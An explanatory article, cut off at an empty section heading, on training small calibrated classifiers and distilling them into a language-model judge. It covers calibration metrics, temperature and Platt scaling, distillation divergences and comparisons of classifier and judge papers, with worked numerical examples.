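# Training small calibrated classifiers and distilling them into a language-model judge

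## Judges, classifiers, calibration and distillation

A language-model judge is a language model that reads one or two outputs from another model and gives a verdict such as "unsafe" or "A is better". Developers use judges for grading that no simple program can do and that human graders do too slowly. Many of these uses need a probability as well as a verdict, and the probability has to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. One proposal is to train several small calibrated classifiers, each on one kind of question, and then use their outputs to train a single general judge.

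Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a Python script that calculates a dose of paracetamol from a child's weight. The chatbot correctly states the standard dose per kilogram and warns about the daily maximum, but its script multiplies that dose by the weight in pounds. The code runs but returns a dose about 2.2 times too high, which could harm the child if the parent relied on it. The answer passes a check of its facts but fails the checks of its code and its safety.

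A judge needs different skills for different domains. According to *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), judging code requires reasoning about functional correctness and edge cases, judging mathematics requires checking the logic step by step, and judging safety requires attention to what the user intends. It is difficult to train one judge in all three skills without each damaging the others.

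### What a judge does

A judge usually writes out its reasoning, the *critique*, before giving its final answer. The *verdict* is that answer together with the probability the judge gives it. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and compute the probability of each token from everything before it. Since the answer comes after the critique, its probability depends on the critique. For example, "unsafe" becomes very likely if the critique of the dosage script mentions the missing conversion from pounds, but may become unlikely if it doesn't. The same judge can therefore give the same answer quite different probabilities on two runs.

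Judges are best known for their use in evaluation, where they replace crude text-matching rules. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) graded 36 models on 15 tasks and compared the results of such rules with reference labels. On multiple-choice questions, the rules ranked Qwen-3 32B about 18 places too low, mostly because they failed to match its answers to the reference.

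Judges also monitor systems in operation. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (LingSante MedGuard Team, 2026) describes a judge that reads medical chatbots' replies and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. The operator then decides whether to accept the reply, have the chatbot revise it or pass it to a person. In one test case, a reply reports a patient's value for one enzyme, 204.50 units per litre, as the value for another, which the laboratory had measured at 39.00. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) adds another use, data filtering, which means selecting text for training.

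A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. A judge that writes a critique and a verdict for this purpose is called a *generative reward model*. Errors do more harm here than in evaluation, because training pushes the other model towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. But a good reward can work well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, and the only reward was another model's probability that the small model's answer was correct. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the actual answer key. A random reward added only 0.65 points, so the training procedure alone does not explain the gain.

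### How a classifier differs

The model that supplied this reward was a *classifier*, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels and writes no text. Given the dosage answer, a safety classifier might return 0.93 for "unsafe" and 0.07 for "safe", without mentioning pounds and kilograms. A *specialist* is a classifier or judge that covers only one domain or criterion.

Classifiers vary widely in size. The one that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained has 210 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in a typical language-model judge. It reads a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. Commercial classifiers known as decision models, which answer any multiple-choice question the user gives them, can be much larger. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Most decision models are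 language models underneath, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* Perplexity's, for example, is a 27-billion-parameter language model with a decision layer in place of its text output.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) describes asking a language model for its verdict as indirect. A program has to extract the decision from the generated text, and the model's probability for that decision is usually unavailable or unreliable.

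There is a way round this that makes the two kinds of model less distinct. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) labels the options A, B, C and so on, takes the scores a language model gives those letters at the point where its answer would begin, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, if A scores 2 and B scores 0, A's probability is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reads decisions from the first answer token in the same way and concludes that a language model already contains a decision model.

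Geuter and colleagues note that such probabilities are not always well calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats calibration as separate from the type of model. A decision model can be badly calibrated, and good calibration does not turn a language model into a decision model, so choosing a classifier does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if cases it gives probability p turn out true a fraction p of the time. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct should be correct. If a calibrated safety classifier gives each of a thousand answers a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, about two hundred of them are unsafe, and the operator can use that estimate to decide whether to pay for a human check of all thousand.

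Two measures are common. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

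$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean probability}_b\bigr|$$

Lower is better for both. Here are ten invented predictions from a safety classifier, which gives each answer a 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 probability of being unsafe.

| Stated probability of "unsafe" | Answers | Actually unsafe | Squared errors | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
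| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.12 |

The Brier score is 1.40 / 10 = 0.14 and the ECE is 0.12. With a cut-off at 0.5, eight of the ten verdicts are right. More than half of the Brier score comes from one answer, the safe one that got 0.9, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. (Ten cases are far too few for a real ECE. In a bin of two, the observed frequency can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.)

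Two other classifiers score the same ten answers. An underconfident one gives 0.6 to every unsafe answer and 0.4 to every safe one. A constant one gives 0.4 to every answer, because four of the ten are unsafe.

| Classifier | Verdicts right | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Timid (0.6 or 0.4) | 10 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Constant (always 0.4) | 6 of 10 | 0.24 | 0 |

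The timid classifier makes no errors, but its probabilities are badly off because the answers it rates at 0.6 are always unsafe. The constant classifier has a perfect ECE but is useless because it gives every answer the same probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor give this as their reason for reporting ECE but never using it to decide a comparison.

The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has a true chance r of being unsafe and the classifier states p, the expected score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is zero only when p equals r, so a classifier can't gain by misreporting its probabilities. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when p is exactly right, and it shrinks only if the classifier can separate answers that are more likely to be unsafe from those that are less likely. The constant classifier's score of 0.24 comes entirely from the second term (0.4 × 0.6).

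Real models show the same patterns. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models on pairs of answers. On questions with definite answers, Kev 4B chose the better answer 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.20. With so few wrong verdicts, nearly all of that error must come from underconfidence. Solar Decide was overconfident on everyday user requests. Its confidence averaged 90%, but it was right in only 67% of cases, and its Brier score of 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. The labels may explain part of this, since some answers marked "worse" may be as good as those marked "better", but other models did much better on the same labels.

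The most accurate judge is not necessarily the best calibrated. In Subramanian's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can spot the correct answer, at 94.7%. Its ECE over several such tests was 0.087. Jev scored 82.3% on JudgeBench, but its ECE was 0.019, the lowest of any judge.

A model that is well calibrated on one set of cases can be poorly calibrated on another. Solar Decide's ECE was 0.03 on the questions with definite answers and 0.25 on the user requests. Papers also calculate ECE differently. The table above sorts cases into bins by the probability of "unsafe", whereas Lukassen and colleagues sort them by the probability of whichever option the model chose. Their method gives the worked example an ECE of 0.04 instead of 0.12, because overconfidence about unsafe answers and underconfidence about safe ones fall into the same bin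 and largely cancel out. A small difference between ECEs from two papers may therefore come from the choice of cases or the method of calculation.

### Teachers, students and soft labels

Distillation trains one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Suppose the teacher is a safety specialist that gives the dosage answer a score of 0.8 for "unsafe". A *hard label* would keep only "unsafe", while a *soft label* keeps the 0.8, which also teaches the student how doubtful the case is.

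In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles, groups of models with combined predictions, into single small models. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) credits the technique to them and to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The 2015 paper introduced the name "knowledge distillation" and the use of soft labels, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models after pretraining.

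Training needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. For a yes/no verdict, let q be the teacher's probability of "unsafe" and p the student's. The *forward KL* averages over the teacher's choices:

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The *reverse KL* averages over the student's:

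$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, but they penalise different mistakes. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that, for text, forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing text the teacher gives low probability, but not for leaving out the teacher's other options.

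For a yes/no verdict, forward and reverse KL differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. Suppose the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.99. The forward KL is 0.43 and the reverse KL is 0.18. As the student approaches certainty, the forward KL grows without limit, because the student's probability for "safe" falls towards zero while the teacher's stays at 0.2. The reverse KL approaches only about 0.22. If the teacher instead gives 0.99 and the student 0.8, the two values swap, and reverse KL penalizes the student's underconfidence more heavily than forward KL does.

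A student that can match its teacher exactly learns the same probabilities from forward and reverse KL, but a weaker student does not. For example, a teacher might correctly give two equally common kinds of answer a 0.99 and a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. A student that cannot tell them apart has to return one probability for both. Minimising forward KL gives the average, 0.745, which is also the true share of unsafe answers, so the student is calibrated. Minimising reverse KL averages the log-odds instead and gives about 0.91, which is too high.

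This matters because *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, generally uses reverse KL. Lambert explains that sampling from the student reverses the divergence because the average is then taken over the student's choices. The method has the advantage of correcting the student on mistakes it actually makes, but reverse KL penalizes overconfidence less than forward KL does.

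### The proposal and its status

The proposal has three steps.

1. Train specialists. Each small classifier learns one kind of question, such as safety, factual accuracy or the correctness of code.
2. Calibrate them. On labelled cases held back from training, adjust each specialist's probabilities until they match observed frequencies, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number.
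3. Distil them into one judge. A language model writes critiques and verdicts, and the specialist for each case corrects the model on the text it has just written. With several teachers, this is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD).

Researchers have tested parts of this method, but there appears to be no published test of the whole method as of early December 2026. Su and colleagues come closest by distilling three specialists into one judge, but their teachers are language models of the same size as the student, and they mainly report accuracy. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a similar procedure with seven teachers, which are also language models. It mainly reports F1 scores, which combine the share of risks that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. Neither accuracy nor F1 measures calibration.

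*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests distillation from a calibrated teacher, Jev. Demir trained an open 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions about which of several legal holdings, if any, a court had cited. The training did not use the correct answers. The student's ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's own 0.056, and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, level with Jev's. This is encouraging for step three, but the experiment covered one teacher, one task and one training run, and included no critique. Training on the correct answers instead gave 74.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.023, so labels were a better training source than Jev's probabilities where they were available. Demir also cites work by Sadoun, Sharif and Banad, who distilled Jev's judgments into small evaluators for chess and for ranking passages of text,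 which are also specialists rather than general judges.

There are three competing views on how to build a judge. The first is to use the small classifiers as they are, without a general judge. The second is *pooled training*, which trains one judge directly on the data of all domains at once. The third is the proposal itself, or at least its core, which is to train specialists separately and then distil them into one judge. The disagreement comes down to five questions: how a classifier can teach a model that writes text, whether to train the judge on its own writing, how to combine several teachers, whether distillation preserves calibration, and whether the finished judge inherits its teachers' errors and remains reliable in use.

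## The case for using small classifiers as they are

The simplest alternative to the proposal is to stop after its second step. An operator who has a calibrated classifier for each kind of question can run all of them on every answer and act on the probabilities, without training a general judge. For the dosage answer, a fact classifier might return a 0.03 probability of an error, a code classifier 0.88 and a safety classifier 0.93. The operator could set a different limit for each, for example blocking any answer with more than a 0.2 probability of being unsafe but accepting a higher probability of a code error.

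A small classifier uses less compute than a judge because it reads the answer once and returns its probabilities, whereas a judge has to write a critique token by token. The operator can also check the classifier's probabilities against labelled cases and correct them. The classifiers are separate, so if the code classifier keeps missing unit errors, its developers can retrain it without affecting the safety classifier. Teaching a general judge to catch unit errors might change its safety verdicts as well, so its developers would have to test both again.

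### Training one classifier

Training starts with examples labelled for one criterion. Human labels are expensive, so developers get most of their labels from language models. To train BERT-as-a-Judge, the 210-million-parameter classifier described earlier, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected about a million sets of question, candidate answer and reference answer, and had a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark each candidate answer as correct or incorrect. Eleven people also labelled a sample, and their 3,212 labels matched the model's 97.5% of the time. Accuracy on multiple-choice and mathematics questions stopped improving beyond 100,000 training examples, but accuracy on questions about a passage of text kept rising.

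In *Luna-2*, Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial set of classifiers from their company, Galileo. The classifiers are trained on customers' real traffic, which people label, and on text written by language models. Some of the generated examples are faithful answers into which a model has inserted a specific falsehood. Where human labelling would take too long, several large models vote on the label. The paper is inconsistent about how much data a criterion needs. It calls 2,000 to 5,000 examples sufficient but also reports training sets of 30,000 to 100,000.

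An *encoder*, such as BERT, processes a whole text at once and represents each token using the tokens on both sides of it. It does not write text. A small added layer, the *head*, turns the encoder's internal summary into a score for each label.

The alternative is a small language model that answers in one word. Luna-2 ends its prompt with a request for "true" or "false" and converts the model's scores for those two words into probabilities, as Geuter and colleagues do with answer letters. Unlike their method, Luna-2 uses training to improve the scores. Goel and colleagues leave the 3-billion-parameter base model unchanged and train only an *adapter*, a set of added weights about 3% of the base model's size. Each criterion has its own adapter, so hundreds of classifiers can share one copy of the base model on a single GPU. When judging whether the supplied documents support an answer, the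 base model had an F1 score of 0.43 alone and 0.95 with an adapter.

Both kinds of model usually learn by minimising the *log loss*. If y is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and p is the classifier's probability of "unsafe", the loss on one example is:

$$\text{loss} = -\bigl[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

The loss is 0.07 if the dosage answer gets 0.93, and 2.66 if it gets 0.07. Training alone often doesn't produce a calibrated classifier, even though the average loss, like the average Brier score, is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by making its scores more extreme. Its confidence then fits the training examples but is too high for new ones.

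### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which *UniGuard* (2026) credits to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It divides every score by one number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The developer chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training.

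Suppose a classifier judges 100 held-out answers, each time giving a score of 3 to the label it picks and 0 to the other. It always assigns the label it picks a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95, but only 82 of its verdicts are right. Dividing the scores by T = 2 changes them to 1.5 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.82 and the average log loss from 0.59 to 0.47. The verdicts stay the same because division doesn't change which score is larger.

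BERT-as-a-Judge needed a temperature of 1.75, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.84 and one of 0.99 to 0.93. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that its calibration was reasonable before scaling and nearly perfect afterwards. They show this with a graph of stated probability against observed accuracy, but they give no ECE and do not say which cases they used to choose the temperature. If they used the cases in the graph, it somewhat overstates the calibration, although fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

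Other classifiers have needed less correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) measured small toxicity classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Their ECE was between 0.025 and 0.049 before temperature scaling, which changed it by at most about 0.01. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four dedicated safety classifiers with six general-purpose language models on items from the same public benchmarks. The dedicated classifiers had an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. However, all four dedicated classifiers are themselves language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are not small.

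Hu's results also weaken the argument for classifiers, because temperature scaling works on general models too. All six general models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0; at 9.0, a stated probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. So better calibration before scaling is a weak reason to prefer a classifier to a language model that answers straight away.

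Defenders of classifiers can reply that temperature scaling requires a model's scores, which are unavailable for some commercial models, and that the probability a judge gives after a critique depends on what the critique contains. But this dependence does not make the probability badly calibrated. Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before giving a verdict, and its ECE of 0.109 was lower than any of the six general models'.

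### When the correction fails

A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit other data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones, where the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Text classifiers regularly face smaller shifts. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), safety classifiers' scores change when someone paraphrases the same content, and smaller models' scores change more. This counts against using small models, although the same paper found that training a classifier to score paraphrases consistently also improved its calibration.

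Defenders reply that recalibration takes little work because it means fitting only one number. Hu did this with about 700 labelled items per model, and an operator who moves a classifier from bank customers to hospital patients could do the same with a few hundred labelled conversations. Noticing a gradual change in the data is harder, because a classifier's probabilities look no different after it becomes overconfident.

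Temperature scaling cannot fix some errors because, with two labels, it moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. One of Hu's models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless items as unsafe. Scaling made the model less confident in these false alarms but did not remove any. *UniGuard* describes how to check for this kind of bias by giving the classifier meaningless text and seeing whether it still favours one label. *Platt scaling* can correct such a bias because it adds a fitted constant to the score as well as multiplying it by a fitted number.

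Temperature scaling also assumes that each case has one right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when people disagree about the label. If six in ten people find a joke offensive, the best probability of "offensive" is arguably 0.6, but a developer who keeps only the majority label fits the temperature to a target of 1.

Labels for calibration still cost money, and Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tried replacing human labels with a language model's own confidence. GPT-5-nano rated texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness and hate speech, and estimated the chance that its rating was within a set distance, such as 10 points, of the human one. They turned each answer into a soft label over bands of the scale, usually ten. For example, a rating of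 72 with 60% confidence would put 0.6 on the band containing 72 and split the remaining 0.4 among the other nine. They then trained BERT on these soft labels, which took about half an hour per dataset on one GPU.

BERT was better calibrated than GPT-5-nano on all nine datasets. On average, the ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. The result is still poor, since always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Hate speech remained the worst case, with an ECE of 0.468. According to the paper's text, the Brier score got worse on a set of sentences from the US central bank's policy meetings, but the paper's table shows an improvement from 0.351 to 0.265.

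The paper's results for Platt scaling are more useful to someone building a classifier. Wang and colleagues applied it directly to GPT-5-nano's stated confidences, using about a thousand labelled examples per dataset. The average ECE fell to 0.023 and the Brier score to 0.161, both far better than BERT's. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.251 and the Brier score 0.258, probably because many confidences were on the wrong side of 0.5 and temperature scaling could at best move them all towards 0.5.

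Wang and colleagues object that Platt scaling makes all the confidences similar, so they reveal little about individual cases. The concern is fair, but the Brier score penalises uninformative probabilities, and Platt scaling still scored much better on it than BERT. Wang and colleagues did not try Platt scaling on BERT's probabilities, so the comparison does not show that the language model is the better starting point. It does suggest that a thousand real labels improve calibration more than any number of a language model's guesses about itself.

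### Accuracy and cost

Small classifiers would be of little use if they were much less accurate than judges, and *JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) was an early argument that they are not. JurEE is a set of encoder classifiers that sort messages to a bank's chatbot into six classes: banking questions, complaints, harmful content, off-topic requests, attacks on the system and signs of a vulnerable customer. Nasrabadi started with real messages and public datasets, and had language models rewrite them in the voices of different customers. Some rewrites deliberately changed the label, such as by turning an ordinary banking question into an attack. A language model then relabelled the new examples, and Nasrabadi kept those where the two labels matched.

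After training on about 41,000 examples, JurEE reached an F1 score of 0.92 on 2,175 test messages. GPT-4o scored 0.59, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.54, or 0.61 when it was queried separately for each class. The gap overstates the advantage of encoders, because the test messages came from the same mixture as JurEE's training data, while the GPT models had only descriptions of the classes. Adding two examples per class raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.54 to 0.67. Both GPT models are also long out of date. Nasrabadi presents probabilities as a main advantage of JurEE over language-model judges but does not measure their calibration.

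BERT-as-a-Judge compared its classifier with stronger baselines, two language models about 60 to 70 times the classifier's size. The table shows how often each of the three models agreed with the Nemotron labels.

| Task | In the encoder's training data? | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Yes | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| SQuAD-v2 (questions on a passage) | Yes | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
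| MATH (mathematics) | Yes | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | No | 93.5% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | No | 88.2% | 89.5% | 92.5% |

The encoder takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. Letting the language models reason before answering did not make them more accurate. But the encoder had an advantage, because the same model labeled both its training data and the test data. On each of the eight tasks missing from its training data, the better of the two language models beat it by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Those gaps are small for such a small model, but they suggest that part of its accuracy comes from having trained on the other tasks.

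Its task is also easier than most judging, because it compares a candidate answer with a reference answer. The parent's dosage script has no reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limit their claims to questions with checkable answers and leave code and open-ended writing to future work.

Luna-2 handles questions without reference answers. The table compares it with GPT-4.1, which reasoned step by step and judged each case three times.

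| Question | Luna-2 (F1) | GPT-4.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text an attempt to override the system's instructions? | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Do the documents support the answer? | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Did the model choose the right tool? | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Luna-2 took about 150 milliseconds to reach a verdict, compared with 3 seconds for GPT-4.1. Goel and colleagues say that Luna-2 costs less than an eightieth as much to run, but they sell the product and their figures are not entirely consistent. They price a thousand GPT-4.1 evaluations at $2.00 in one place and $3.60 in another, and a thousand Luna-2 evaluations at $0.01 to $0.02, which would make Luna-2 100 to 360 times cheaper. A large saving is still plausible, because Luna-2 is a small model that produces a single token.

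The paper's claim about probabilities has less support. It describes Luna-2's scores as calibrated but reports neither an ECE nor a Brier score. Its curves show how well the scores separate true cases from false ones, but dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration without changing those curves. The best evidence that classifiers can give trustworthy probabilities therefore comes from other work, such as the toxicity classifiers above and Subramanian's tests of Jev.

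The evidence for keeping classifiers separate is also weaker than the argument for it. Nasrabadi tried six separate small encoders, one per class, which got an F1 score of 0.89 and took 89 seconds to run on the whole test set. A single encoder of the same size, shared by all six classes, got 0.88 in 2.7 seconds. Luna-2's adapters are a reasonable compromise because they share the compute-intensive base model but still let developers retrain one criterion at a time.

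### New criteria and missing explanations

A classifier can only return the labels it has learned. Nasrabadi acknowledges that a fixed list of risks makes JurEE hard to adapt to new domains, and Hu's comparison shows how much harm such gaps can let through. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. The dedicated classifiers did, on average, raise fewer false alarms than the general models.

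Suppose the operator of the medical chatbot decides that it should never give doses for babies under three months. A general judge can apply the rule as soon as someone adds it to the prompt, but a classifier needs new examples and new training. Defenders reply that this is no longer much work, because language models can write and label the examples, and training BERT-as-a-Judge on 100,000 examples took two GPU hours. They can add that nobody knows how far to trust the judge's probabilities on the new rule until someone has labelled some cases, which could also be used to calibrate a classifier. But an operator with fifty criteria has to maintain fifty classifiers, and still needs some way of combining their probabilities into one decision.

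The other common complaint is that a classifier gives no reasons, so the parent would not learn what is wrong with the script. One solution is to run the classifier on everything and ask a language model to explain only the answers the classifier flags, which keeps most of the saving.

Written reasons may also have little to do with the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a safety judge that reasons before answering, and found that regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision already made, but a judge that found the same real fault every time would also keep reaching the same verdict. Na's classifier, which writes no reasoning, was slightly better than that judge at spotting harmful replies but worse at spotting harmful requests.

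Na expects written reasoning to help when a decision needs intermediate steps, as in arithmetic or a proof, and to matter less when the evidence of harm is plain in the reply. A threat or an insult is usually plain, but finding the fault in the dosage script requires tracing the units of the child's weight through the code.

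## The case for training one judge directly on all the data

An operator with fifty criteria can train one judge on the labels for all of them instead of maintaining fifty classifiers. Each training example states its criterion in words, so the judge learns to apply whatever criterion the prompt contains. Defenders of this approach, called pooled training, argue that training a separate classifier for each criterion gives each one only a small share of the data and requires an extra distillation stage to produce a general judge.

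### What criteria have in common

Different criteria often need the same skill. The bug in the faulty dosage script is both a coding error and a danger to the child, and to find it, a judge of either code quality or safety has to follow the child's weight through the code. A shared judge can learn to do this from code examples and use it in a safety verdict. A safety specialist trained on threats and dangerous requests would see few examples that teach this skill.

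Pooling also lets developers cover criteria that have few examples. *RubriX* (2026) describes a judge trained on 34,261 examples across 2,284 criteria, an average of 15 per criterion. That is far too few to train a separate classifier for each, since the lowest number of examples Goel and colleagues give for a Luna-2 criterion is 2,000. Pooling can also be used to train judges that don't write critiques, such as the RubriX judge, an encoder with about 8 billion parameters.

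A shared judge may be able to apply a criterion that wasn't in its training data, such as the medical operator's rule against giving doses for babies under three months. Lim, Choi and Kim argue in *Reliable to Expressive* that judging safety means following a rubric, and that a judge should apply the criteria it receives instead of memorising one template. They therefore generate varied rubrics for the training examples. They also cite evidence that changes in style alone shifted the share of harmful cases that existing safety judges missed by up to 0.24. But Singh, Xu and colleagues found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that every judge they trained did somewhat worse on questions outside its training data.

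If the shared judge is weak in one domain, its developer can specialise it then. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes training a shared judge first and then fitting an adapter to 200 to 500 human-labelled examples from the new domain. The stated reason is that judges trained on narrow data generalise poorly. For instance, Skywork-Critic-70B does well on RewardBench, a common test of judges, but badly on JudgeBench, another common test. Specialising last needs few labels, but it creates a separate version of the judge for each domain, which brings back some of the maintenance that pooling was meant to remove.

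### Supervised training on ratings

The simplest way to train a shared judge is to collect ratings and train the judge to reproduce them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) did this for philosophical and strategic arguments, which have no answer key. It trained on data from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 criticisms of short texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, AI safety and politics. Experts rated each criticism for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and also gave it an overall rating. The judge had to predict the overall rating. Experts do not fully agree on such ratings, and the research group Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 for the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts'. The estimate is based on about 50 arguments, and four to six people rated each one independently.

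The developers asked a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for a single digit from 0 to 9. They converted its scores for the ten digits into probabilities and took the average:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

The model writes no critique, partly because the experts had left few written comments for it to learn from. Skipping the critique cost little. Before training, the model's ranking error was 0.1082 from the digit probabilities and 0.0997 when it reasoned first and the developers averaged three runs. (The error measure compares criticisms of the same text and rises when the judge ranks a pair in a different order from the expert.)

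It would be possible to train only the average, but that has a flaw. If the expert's rating is 3, a model can get the average exactly right by giving digit 0 a probability of two thirds and digit 9 a probability of one third. The developers instead trained the whole distribution towards a soft label, a bell curve (Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating μ, with a width σ:

$$t_k = \frac{e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(j-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} t_k \ln p_k$$

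For a rating of 3 and an illustrative width of 1, the target gives digit 3 a probability of 0.40, digits 2 and 4 0.24 each, digits 1 and 5 0.05 each, and the others almost nothing. Suppose the judge gives one digit a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine 0.05.

| Digit the judge favours | Loss with the Gaussian target | Loss with a hard label of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.04 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 3.00 |
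| 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The hard label punishes a near miss as heavily as a bad one, whereas the Gaussian target punishes it less. That suits ratings about which experts themselves are unsure. (The Gaussian loss never reaches zero. Its minimum here is about 1.42, when the judge's probabilities equal the target's.)

Three passes through a few hundred training examples reduced the error on unseen criticisms in all five splits of the data, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The developers then tried twelve passes on one of the splits. The error there fell from 0.1106 before training to 0.0758 after three passes and 0.0532 after twelve, although the longer run used 262 training examples instead of 343. On Mandarin translations of the same test criticisms, it fell from 0.0980 to 0.0547, so the judge had learned more than the experts' reactions to particular English phrases.

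Most of the improvement came from recognising bad criticisms. One test set had 58 model-written criticisms that the expert rated 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above, and the trained model rated none that high. For 42 equally poor human-written criticisms, the share fell from 10% to none. The untrained model may have overrated the model-written ones more often because they were fluent. But other judge models had filtered those criticisms before they entered the dataset, so the ones that remained were more likely than usual to fool a judge.

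This is good evidence that a few hundred expert ratings can improve a judge without specialists or distillation. It is weaker evidence for pooling, because the examples cover many subjects but only one kind of question. The trained model is also effectively a classifier with ten labels, and its probabilities are not necessarily calibrated. Training pulls their spread towards a width the developers chose, which may not match how much the experts actually disagreed.

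### Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

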